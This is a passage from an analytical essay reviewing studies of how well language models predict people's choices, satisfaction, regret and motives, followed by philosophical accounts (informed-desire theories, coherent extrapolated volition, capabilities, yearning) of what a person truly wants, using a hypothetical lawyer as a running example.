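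Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed about 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. So GPT-5.4's answer is a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another stranger's answer.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because people answer inconsistently. When respondents saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they picked the same one only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and his co-authors tried to separate this inconsistency from real disagreement by assuming that a person sometimes follows her true preference and otherwise picks at random. If *r* is the correlation between her answers on the two occasions, she picks at random with probability 1 − √*r*. This probability is 0.301 for people (*r* = 0.49) and 0.088 for GPT-5.4 answering immediately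 (*r* = 0.83). Under this assumption, any remaining disagreement between people must come from different preferences. The researchers estimate that, for the average pair, 20.4 percent of people truly prefer the less popular story.

If GPT-5.4 always knew the majority's true preference, the correlation between its answers and people's answers would be

(1 − 0.301) × (1 − 0.088) × (1 − 2 × 0.204) ≈ 0.377.

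The actual correlation was 0.326, which is 86 percent of what it would be if the model always matched the majority. This gives the estimate that the model correctly infers the majority preference in 86 percent of pairs, or 92 percent when it reasons first. The calculation assumes that the model guesses in the remaining pairs and is right half the time, so its underlying choice would match the majority's in about 93 percent of all pairs, or 96 percent when it reasons first.

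These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure for immediate answers could plausibly be as low as 63 percent or as high as 100. The calculation also assumes that people pick at random as often on easy pairs as on close ones, which seems unlikely.

The researchers also compared trade-offs. They had varied income and age at death independently, so they could estimate how strongly each affects the chance that a story gets picked. Dividing the effect of a longer life by the effect of income gives the value of the extra years in income, and so in dollars. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it responded 1.27 times as strongly as people to income and 1.84 times as strongly to a longer life, so it valued a longer life about 1.45 times as highly as people did. It valued avoiding hardship at work about 32 percent less than people did. Neither difference in valuation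 was statistically significant.

Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing these trade-offs. With reasoning, it valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure, a significant difference. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model find the most striking feature of a story, whereas weighing years against dollars may depend more on intuition. People also slightly favoured whichever story came first, but when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it favoured the second story about five times as strongly as people favoured the first.

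All these results are about the typical American. The researchers write that whether a model can reveal a specific person's preferences "lies beyond what we can establish". They gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the respondent's answers to eight questions on subjects such as risk, working extra for pay and the importance of a long life. This changed the model's choices but hardly improved their agreement with the respondent's. With all the details, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for immediate answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The lawyer may well be among the roughly one in five people who disagree with the majority, and nothing in this study suggests that GPT-5.4 would detect this.

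In this study, a model's answer was correct if it matched what people picked. If most people overestimate how much a higher income would add to their lives, a model that overestimates it equally is scored as correct. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet tell whether GPT-5.4 recovers people's preferences or copies their systematic biases.

### What a particular person would choose

Past choices may be a better guide to an individual than a questionnaire. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways to instruct an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs. Two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict each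 participant's new choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the written instructions. Participants had a reason to take the instructions seriously, because an agent's choice could determine their bonus payment.

The agent with past choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the agent with written instructions 71 percent. An agent with no information about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how people generally choose between lotteries. A standard economic formula, fitted to each person's 13 earlier choices, reached 75 percent, so Claude used those choices about as well as the formula did.

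An agent given two of a person's earlier choices did as well as one given her written instructions, as long as the choices came from the more difficult questions. The written instructions seem to fall short because people leave things out. When Ellis and Huang asked Claude to write instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent given those instructions was right 73 percent of the time. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as the participants' own.

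The agent given written instructions was least accurate for people whose choices conflict with standard economic theory. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed sum to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger sum to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. According to the theory, dividing both chances by four should not change which option they prefer. For each additional pattern of this kind, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent given written instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent given past choices. People disagree about whether such patterns are mistakes, but correctly predicting them counts equally toward the agent's accuracy either way.

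Participants were also poor judges of which agent understood them better. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of them, written instructions for 28 percent, and the rest were tied. Ellis and Huang asked each participant to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those without a tie, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their poor choices came from wrong expectations. This result suggests that the lawyer might not know whether an assistant would represent her better by learning from her words or from her behaviour.

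When the researchers gave one agent both past choices and written instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' different training methods explain this. If this difference carries over to ordinary life, two assistants could read the lawyer's remark about friendship and her record of late evenings and lean towards different views of what she wants, without either developer having told her which kind of evidence its assistant favours.

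However, the experiment was not designed to study a conflict like hers. The participants were trying to describe the same preferences they acted on, and they mostly failed by being vague. Ellis and Huang leave to future research the cases where people's words and choices really diverge, for instance because of impatience or a wish to look good. They point out that the person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases, which makes it difficult to evaluate the agent at all.

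### How satisfied people are

Models have done worse at predicting satisfaction. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and circumstances. Each model received a description of a person, including characteristics such as age, education, income, health, country and sense of freedom, and predicted how satisfied she was with her life on a scale from 0 to 10. The study compared these predictions with the ratings people had given in the survey.

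The researchers compared the models with ordinary regression, a statistical method that gives each characteristic a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on 80 percent of the sample and tested them on the other 20 percent. On average, regression was off by 1.37 points, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 by 1.57, and Gemma 3, which did worst, by 1.80. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a difference of 0.4 points is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

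The comparison favours regression, because it could learn from the ratings of about 51,000 people in the same survey and the language models got no such examples. The fourth model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may do better than any of these. Even so, a developer with survey data on the people it wants to help may serve them better by using a simple formula than by asking a language model.

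All the methods made their largest errors with people who were dissatisfied, and this pattern was especially strong for the language models. A method whose estimates stay near the middle of the scale will be nearly right about most people and badly wrong about the few who are miserable, who are usually the people an adviser would be most concerned about.

The models also understated differences between countries. After allowing for individual circumstances, satisfaction in other countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, although the descriptions named each person's country. For example, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and the models did not predict this. The models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom,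 and three of the four gave too much to education. An assistant with these tendencies might underestimate how much controlling her own hours matters to the lawyer.

The researchers suspected that the models rely on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers claiming, for instance, that hearing unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less so. They then asked the models to predict how satisfied people would be in situations between these two, such as hearing whispers from fairy friends. In three of the four models, predictions changed gradually from one situation to the other, though the papers covered only those two. When the researchers reversed the claims, the predictions changed in the opposite direction.

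It is unclear how damaging this finding is. A person who took the same papers seriously might also guess that whispering fairies are nearly as good as unicorns, since she would have no other evidence. The tendency is more worrying where real evidence exists and common phrases contradict it. For example, people often describe education as a route to a good life, but it has only a modest link to satisfaction after controlling for income and health.

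Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tried to correct an error by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the world. Its predictions for the sub-Saharan countries improved, though a gap remained. Its predictions for Latin America also changed. The team later published the work in a journal as *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025).

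Even if a model correctly predicts that the lawyer will answer 6, we don't know whether she would have answered 5 or 8 if she had opened a small practice.

### From screenshots to motives

Some researchers want systems to go beyond predicting behaviour and infer the reasons for it, as Kleinberg and his co-authors recommended. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this from recordings of people's computer use. A program takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and a language model summarises what she is doing. Another language model then groups observations from each day that recur or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive that could explain each group. The same observation can belong to several groups. Finally, the model repeats the process with the motives proposed over several days to find which persist.

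The grouping matters because a single observation can support opposite conclusions. If someone spends the morning on small administrative tasks and also volunteers for extra duties, the system would lean towards the explanation that she is taking on too much for other people. If she instead has several important tasks unfinished, it may conclude that she is using the small ones to put them off. As with the lawyer's late evenings, behaviour alone doesn't settle a person's motives, so the system has to rely on the language model's existing assumptions about people.

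Zhao and colleagues tested the results on nine people, who let the program record their screens for at least four days. Each person rated statements from the new system and from an existing one that mostly reports facts, such as that the person uses a certain timer website. They rated each statement from −3 to 3 for accuracy and for depth, meaning whether it revealed something important about who they are. The new system scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for the existing one. The new system scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, but this difference was not statistically significant.

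The study judged each statement's accuracy by the participant's own opinion of it, which may be unreliable. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and they rated it highly as a description of themselves. A statement that someone takes on many commitments without a single clear focus could also fit many people. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in statements written about other participants. With only 87 ratings for each of the two systems, the study could also easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

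In a separate trial, 12 other people let the program observe them for at least four days and then rated actions that an AI agent proposed for tasks they were working on. The agent used the inferred motives for some proposals and only facts about the task for others. For example, when it used only the task facts, it proposed an outline for one participant's report on AI and social media. When it also used the motives, it proposed a plan of short work sessions with breaks, because the system had inferred that she switched to social media when her work felt uncertain.

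Participants rated the proposals based on motives as better at meeting their underlying needs (4.60 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and equally useful for the task. This is encouraging but very little evidence. The 140 ratings came from only 12 people, all frequent users of language models, who were rating descriptions of what the agent would do. Nobody followed up with them to find out whether the short work sessions helped.

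The system detected that one participant spent time cooking with friends when he could have been doing research, and it treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two activities competed for his time but not that the cooking was bad for him, though the suggestion briefly made him wonder whether his life was in disarray. The system had plausibly identified a conflict, but it also added a judgement about which activity should take priority. A similar system could easily tell the lawyer that her friendships are getting in the way of her promotion.

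Others reacted very differently. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach a conclusion the system had drawn about her. Such conclusions may be correct and valuable, but the published averages combine claims that someone is failing by her own standard with other claims about motives, so we can't tell how often the system is right when it makes the first kind of claim.

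### Regret as a measure of mistakes

A newer study comes closer to detecting mistakes, although only small ones. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which social media sessions people would regret in *Before You Scroll Again*. They followed 21 Android users for seven days, collected data from their phones and a cheap smartwatch, and asked how much they regretted each session, 1,445 in all. Predictions were checked against the person's own reported regret, so a long session counted as harmless if she was glad of it.

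The researchers could predict regret moderately well using only information from before a session began, such as the time of day, the previous app and the person's heart rate. Given one session that a person regretted more than usual and one that she didn't, the predictions would rank them correctly about 74 percent of the time. But they met the researchers' standard for practical use for only five of the 19 participants with enough watch data. On average, the watch data improved the predictions very little.

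The study also found that regret depended much more on whether people used the app longer than they intended than on how long they used it. That supports judging a session by the user's intention, as the lawyer does when she sets her app to stop after five videos. However, participants themselves reported both their regret and the gap between intended and actual use, so someone in a bad mood might exaggerate both.

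Ahmed and colleagues studied mainly students and based their predictions on phone and watch measurements, so the study is weak evidence of what language models can do. Regret just after a session may also fade within days. Still, the study shows that researchers can predict how a person will judge her own behaviour and then check the prediction, and they could do the same with larger goals.

### A study of mistaken goals

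Models can predict reasonably well what the typical American would choose, and knowing a person's past choices somewhat improves their predictions for that person, at least for lotteries. They can roughly predict satisfaction, but the models that researchers have compared with regression were less accurate than regression. None of the four main studies above tested whether models can detect when a person's goal is mistaken. To test this, researchers would have to record a model's judgement of a person's goal and then wait to see whether that person comes to agree.

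Researchers could start with 3,000 adults who have recently begun to pursue something important, such as a promotion, a degree or a move to another city. Each person would first explain why she wants it, what would make it worthwhile, and what would make her think she had been wrong to pursue it. She would also estimate how likely that is. For the next three months, she would keep a diary and answer occasional questions on her phone about what she was doing and how she felt.

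A language model would then read these records and estimate the probability that she will eventually judge the pursuit a mistake. To prevent it from getting full credit for vague pessimism, it would also have to name the standard that the pursuit fails and give evidence for this. The researchers would keep its answers from the participants and interviewers. If the lawyer learned that a model had called her promotion a mistake, she might change her opinion, and the study would then be testing the effect of AI advice.

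Interviewers would return after one, three and five years and ask each person to judge the pursuit by the reasons she gave at the start and by what she cares about now. Before answering, she would hear the best case for and against her choice, preferably from people who had made the same choice and people who had made the opposite one. She would answer again a month later, and her verdict would count only if it stayed the same. The interviewers would also ask whether she would have made the same choice given what she could have known at the time, because a lawyer who loses a promotion to the managing partner's nephew may have been unlucky without having made a mistake.

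Some people will have changed their standards by then. A lawyer who wanted to make partner may come to care more about her father, or may persuade herself that she never wanted it. The researchers should not assume that the later standard is wiser. They should report the results by both the original standard and the later one, because the model may do well by only one of them.

The researchers should also compare the model's forecasts with simpler ones, such as the person's own estimate, a close friend's, and a regression based on her mood and her reasons for pursuing the goal. They should also test the model with only her age, job and goal. If its forecasts are as accurate with those as with three months of diaries, they reflect general views about lawyers and promotions and nothing specific to her. Giving the model somebody else's diary would be another useful check.

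We can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the pursuit was a mistake and 0 means that it wasn't. Lower scores are better. If 20 percent of the pursuits turn out to be mistakes, a forecaster who says 20 percent for everyone gets an average score of 0.16, so a model has to score below 0.16 to show that it can tell which pursuits are mistakes.

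Even a model that beats it could be a poor adviser. Suppose 2,000 people stay in the study and 400 of them conclude that they made a mistake. A model that flags 80 percent of the mistakes and 20 percent of the sound pursuits would flag 320 of each, so half of the people it flagged would have been right to carry on. The researchers should therefore report how often a flag is correct, as well as how many mistakes the model catches.

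The study still couldn't compare the lawyer's promotion with the small practice she never opened. Researchers could address this by adapting Levitt's coin-toss experiment. They would recruit people who are undecided about a change, have the model predict which of them would gain from it by their own standards, and then toss a coin to decide whether each person makes it. If the change helped the people the model picked more than it helped the rest, the model would have identified something useful about their choices. Like Levitt's experiment, this would leave out people who have never doubted what they are doing, so it could not replace the longer study.

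The long study would take years, and the models it started with would be obsolete by the end. But the researchers could give the early diaries to newer models, as long as the diaries and the final interviews stayed out of the training data.

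## Is there a neutral standard for what a person really wants?

If researchers return to the lawyer after five years, give her the best case for and against her promotion, and record her conclusion that it was a mistake, they are using her later judgement as the standard. They might have got a different result if they had used her happiness or the plans she made on Sundays. A model that calls her pursuit mistaken also needs a standard, even if nobody wrote one down for it. A standard would be neutral if she, her friend and the model's developer could all accept it without first agreeing on how people ought to live. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several candidates.

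### A better-informed version of her

The best-known proposal takes a person's own wants and corrects them for ignorance. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation and reasons flawlessly about how to achieve her ends. He asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place, and he counts something as good for A if it satisfies an interest of that kind. He doesn't use what A+ wants for herself because their needs differ. A may badly need information, while A+ has no use for more.

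Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his imaginary adviser, would want him to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them unappealing. Tad, another traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and recovers. Railton explains the difference by saying Tad's wants fit his interests better. Facts about a traveller's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and the adviser's opinion only reflects those facts.

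This account allows the lawyer to be wrong about her own good without relying on anyone else's tastes. Suppose she stays late only to win a partnership that the senior partner has secretly promised to someone else. A+ would know this and want her to go home. This verdict doesn't assume that friends matter more than work. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticises such theories but accepts that it is attractive to link a person's good to her motivations, as they do. If her good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to explain why she should take an interest in it.

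The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should correct the lawyer's wants at all. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if the lawyer's wants determine what is good for her, her present wants should be enough. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information shows a person what she is really choosing. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, yet would love it if she tried it. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would include cleansing her palate between flavours, and the people running the test could do this without any opinion about which flavour is best.

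That is a good reply for ice cream, but it is less convincing for a career, which changes the person who pursues it. Sobel himself had earlier called the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare whole lives, A+ has to know what each is like for the person living it, and a written description may not convey this. If she lived the lives one after another, she would carry her memories from each into the next. After thirty years as a partner in a large firm, she would experience a small practice differently from the lawyer, who would come to it without those years. A+ could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She might then find that she had judged the lives differently in each of them, with no obvious way to combine the verdicts.

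Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper point that the limitations the theory removes help shape what we can value. An evening with a friend may matter to the lawyer partly because she has so few such evenings.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern sets out Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism* and replies that it requires an adviser who never errs. Agents following any moral theory may err, so this requirement would rule out every theory. If we let A+ make mistakes, she can compare lives roughly, as people already do. A reader of the essay suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. These replies defend the theory for easy comparisons, such as another reader's example of a day with a good book and a day among angry baboons. They help less with the lawyer, because the firm and the small practice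 could easily be incomparable.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that the adviser may also be a stranger to the person she advises. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack empathy, while her adviser needs empathy to know how the friends feel. She may then care no more about her adviser's wishes than somebody who hates chocolate cares that an imaginary version of herself loves it. Some lives also require different characters. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness might have no personality left to make her prefer one to the other.

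This objection is serious because the theory was supposed to prevent that. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such accounts is that we must not judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. Sarch (2010) responds by rejecting the idea that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for that idea succeeds. But without that idea, the theory loses much of the attraction that Loeb described. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead counts a person's ideals among her motivations. An adviser who starts from both the lawyer's ambition and her wish to be a better friend is less alien to her.

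Norlin suggests giving the adviser only as much information as the person herself could take in. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, similarly argues that what the adviser can reasonably want for her depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. This modest version seems the best for a model to use. The model could tell the lawyer about the secret promise, and she could check it. But she can't take in everything, so somebody has to decide which facts she hears and in what order.

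### When the order of reflection matters

Railton mentions this problem in a footnote. We often know how a small change in belief would affect a person's wants. For example, Lonnie would stop wanting to drink the milk if he knew what it would do to him. Railton suggests that many small changes could add up to A+ if their order doesn't affect the result, though he admits that this is a big "if".

The same assumption matters for a well-known 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a powerful AI should serve people's *volition*, roughly what they would decide if they understood the situation. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A does not help him. Yudkowsky's standard for humanity as a whole is our *coherent extrapolated volition*. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his definition,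 which is roughly what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were closer to being the people we want to be and had "grown up farther together". The AI would follow this wish only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it would extrapolate and interpret them as we would want it to. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that repeatedly predicts what idealised people would want and finds the desires that converge.

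The proposal is attractive because its designers don't have to list what is good, so they don't permanently commit everyone to their own opinions. It works best if people reach the same conclusions however they go about reflecting.

A small model shows how this can fail. Let *x* be how far the lawyer favours friendship over work, from 0 to 1, and suppose she starts at 0.5. She talks to a retired colleague who regrets neglecting his friends, and to another who is proud of his career. She takes each of them as seriously as she already sympathises with his view. The regretful colleague therefore moves her a fraction *x* of the way towards 1, and the proud one moves her a fraction 1 − *x* of the way towards 0:

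after the regretful colleague, *x* becomes *x* + *x*(1 − *x*)

after the proud colleague, *x* becomes *x* − *x*(1 − *x*).

If she meets the regretful colleague first, she moves to 0.75 and then back to 0.56. If she meets the proud one first, she moves to 0.25 and then up to 0.44. The order of the two conversations therefore decides whether she leans towards friendship or work. More reflection widens the gap. If she keeps talking to them in turn, after five rounds she is at 0.98 or 0.02, depending only on who spoke first.

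Someone who reasons by Bayesian inference, however, reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order. So the order need not matter when the lawyer is learning facts, such as who the partner has promised to promote. It can matter when what she hears changes who she thinks is worth listening to, which seems common when people think about how to live.

The order also matters when we combine the wishes of many people. *CEV* argues that people agree more about concrete, nearby cases than about distant ideals, and that the wish to be better people draws on those ideals. The further we extrapolate, the harder agreement is to find. It therefore suggests finding what humanity agrees on first and extrapolating afterwards. That might avoid some of the disagreement, but it gives more weight to what people agree on now, including their shared prejudices.

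Yudkowsky expected that a person's decisions might be unpredictable, which he called *spread*, and he counted people as agreeing only where each person's wishes were neither spread out nor self-contradictory. This is a sensible precaution for a powerful AI, but it leaves the lawyer without an answer if she could end up at either 0.98 or 0.02. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that people can certainly be wrong about how to get what they already value, but that beyond this they have to choose which hypothetical selves to treat as authorities. On this view, the lawyer partly decides what sort of person to become, and even a model with perfect foresight could only describe the possibilities.

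### Which choices should count

Economists have looked for a standard that relies on actual choices and needs no imaginary adviser. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel separated a person's options from *ancillary conditions*, which are circumstances that may influence her choice without affecting how good the options are for her, such as when she chooses or which option is listed first. By their rule, option *a* is better for her than option *b* if she never chooses *b* when *a* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

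The rule gives only a partial ranking. Suppose that on Sunday the lawyer books dinner with her friend for Thursday, and at six on Thursday she cancels and works. She has chosen each option over the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. But if she never cancels a dinner just to tidy her inbox, the rule counts dinner as better for her than tidying.

Bernheim and Rangel would also set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for instance because her attention or memory failed. If the lawyer worked on Thursday because she misread her calendar and thought the dinner was next week, an analyst would disregard that choice and go by the booking. The rule's main strength is that an analyst who dislikes a choice cannot exclude it without evidence of confusion.

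In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists remove the shell's errors and expect to find stable preferences underneath. But a cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might feel more like eating whichever is at the front. He would then have made no error of reasoning, and he would have no hidden preference between cake and fruit for economists to recover.

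The lawyer may be like this customer. On Sunday she feels like dinner and on Thursday she feels like working, and neither feeling has to come from an error. Bernheim later replied that his approach doesn't require stable preferences and allows people to form their judgements as they choose. That seems right about the rule, which leaves the conflict between her two choices unresolved. The objection is more damaging for models that always put the planner's preferences first, such as the one that treats a long-run self's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

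Even the modest rule contains a normative assumption, because somebody has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. The lawyer could say that going to dinner exhausted is a different option from the dinner she pictured on Sunday. If we agree, her two choices don't conflict.

### People who are content with little

Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes an argument that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if, among other things, they are good judges of it. People may be poor judges if they have learned to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour, without noticing that he is adapting. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those formed by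 deliberately training oneself to be content or by learning through experience that something is not worth having.

One way to tell adaptation from experience is to make the option available again. If the lawyer loses interest in her friends whenever the firm is busy and regains it as soon as work slows down, she has probably been adapting. If she has had plenty of free evenings and still prefers the office, experience is the better explanation.

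People adapt to their circumstances, so their satisfaction is doubtful evidence as well. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because people in lasting deprivation learn to expect little and to stop complaining. A model that relied on such answers would conclude that the widows needed less help than the widowers.

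In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described an Indian woman, Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for years while men got the better-paid work. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that we need a standard that doesn't depend on how satisfied people are. She lists ten central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy, having attachments to other people and having some control over their surroundings. People remain free not to use them. By this standard, the lawyer isn't making a mistake if she can leave at six and chooses not to. If the firm would dismiss her for leaving, it is denying her something important, even if she has stopped minding.

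Nussbaum's list is the clearest protection against treating resignation as consent. One objection is that somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Nussbaum replies that people with very different religions and ways of life could endorse it, and that it protects opportunities without dictating how anyone uses them. The list still contains a judgement about which opportunities matter.

Observers can also see adaptation where there is none. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive often assume that disability is bad for them, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that a woman who goes along with an unfair custom may know that it is unfair and be getting something she needs in return. An observer who suspects adaptation therefore has good reason to find out what options the person has had,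 but only weak reason to overrule her.

### Reasons and attention

Some AI researchers have concluded that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking of options leaves out most of this content. If the lawyer ranks work above dinner, the ranking does not record whether she is thinking of her client, her mortgage or her mother's approval. The paper also argues that a reasonable person may hold values she cannot measure on a single scale.

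"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" instead proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. The comparison with human professions makes this plausible, since a good accountant can do a great deal for the lawyer without a theory of her whole life. But people with different conceptions of the good may still disagree about whether a good assistant should bring up her cancelled dinners. The proposal is mainly a way to judge the assistant's conduct, and it leaves open whether the lawyer is pursuing the wrong thing.

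Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman look for values in what people attend to when they make a meaningful choice. Their 2024 paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describes a method in which a language model interviews people. It might ask the lawyer about an evening that felt meaningful, and she might recall noticing that her friend was working up to something difficult and giving her time to say it. If attending to this seemed worthwhile in itself, and not just useful for another goal, it counts as one of her values. She might say "friendship" out of politeness, but a detail like this is harder to make up and would help her more in planning an evening.

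The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. Participants described their values and then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a *moral graph*, which shows the values people consider wiser in each situation. About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out on top.

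These results are encouraging for a method of collecting values, but they don't show that the descriptions were accurate. A language model conducted the interviews and helped to word the values, so it may have led people to describe themselves in its terms. People can also approve of a description that would fit almost anyone, as Forer's students did. The method lets people reject or revise the wording, which gives them more control than a system that infers their values without consulting them. But the choice of question still affects the result. The lawyer would probably describe different values if the interviewer asked about her proudest day in court.

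### Yearning and goodness

The alignment researcher John Wentworth distrusts the kind of noble answer that an interview may produce. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he says that a person's values are roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it (Wentworth, 2025). He calls this feeling "yumminess". His own values include a mathematical account of how minds work and a great night of dancing. By "goodness" he means the messages that people spread about what others should value. He argues that people mostly can't choose what they yearn for, so messages that conflict with it tend to produce shame without changing the yearning. One of his examples is a gay man in a society that condemns his attraction to men.

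Wentworth recommends keeping the parts of goodness that help to satisfy one's values in the long run, rather than acting on every impulse. He describes a man, Albert, who throws out all the conventional rules and may end up broke, in prison or excluded by people who would otherwise have trusted him.

His standard could reverse the usual reading of the lawyer's week. If she yearns for the difficult brief and feels nothing when she imagines dinner, she may only be repeating what others taught her when she says friendship matters most. She could be pursuing what she values and feeling guilty about it for no good reason.

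Readers raised several objections to the essay. One values helping sick friends on reflection, but feels only annoyance at the thought of buying and delivering their groceries. Another points out that a new relationship feels more exciting than a ten-year relationship that the person values far more. Both cases suggest that yearning understates how much people value familiar commitments, such as the lawyer's friendship.

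Other readers question the distinction itself. A 12-year-old girl may love a style of clothing because older teenagers wear it, and her enthusiasm is still real. Wentworth agrees that her love of the style is part of her values if the style itself excites her, wherever that feeling came from, but not if she only wants people to like her. A critic replies that he sorts some values by how they feel and others by where they came from, which is like dividing computers into laptops and machines that run Unix.

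The hardest case is a heroin addict who hates his craving. Like the gay man who is ashamed of his attraction, he yearns for something society condemns and wishes he didn't. Yet the reader who raises the case thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is mistaken. The strength of their yearning can't distinguish the two. Wentworth's answer is that drugs can overwrite a person's values. People usually want to avoid this beforehand, but afterwards, from their own point of view, they have no particular reason to reverse the change. This is consistent, but Frankfurt's unwilling addict would surely disagree, because he does have a reason to reverse it.

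### One lawyer, several verdicts

Suppose the lawyer books a dinner on Sunday and, with a clear head, cancels it at six on Thursday. She is free to leave, and the partnership is still open to her. She longs to work on the brief more than to go to dinner, and expects that to continue. When an interviewer asks about her most meaningful evenings, she talks about listening to her friend. She would leave the firm if she first heard from lawyers who regret their careers, but stay if she first heard from lawyers who are proud of theirs.

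| Standard | Is she making a mistake by working? | A fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's informed adviser | Unclear, because the answer depends on the order of learning | The partner has promised the post to someone else |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | No verdict, because her extrapolated wishes diverge | Every order of reflection leads her to leave |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | No verdict, because both choices count | She misread her calendar on Thursday |
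| Nussbaum's capabilities | No, because she is able to see her friend | The firm would dismiss her for leaving |
| Values found in meaningful choices | Probably, if work keeps crowding out the listening | She describes a day in court in the same way |
| Wentworth's yearning | No | She would yearn for the friendship if she lost it |

The standards conflict even though they all start from the same facts about her, and more data about her week would not resolve the conflict. Asking which standard she would accept on reflection is not a neutral way to choose, because it already gives reflection priority over yearning and capability. Her answer may also depend, again, on whom she talks to first.

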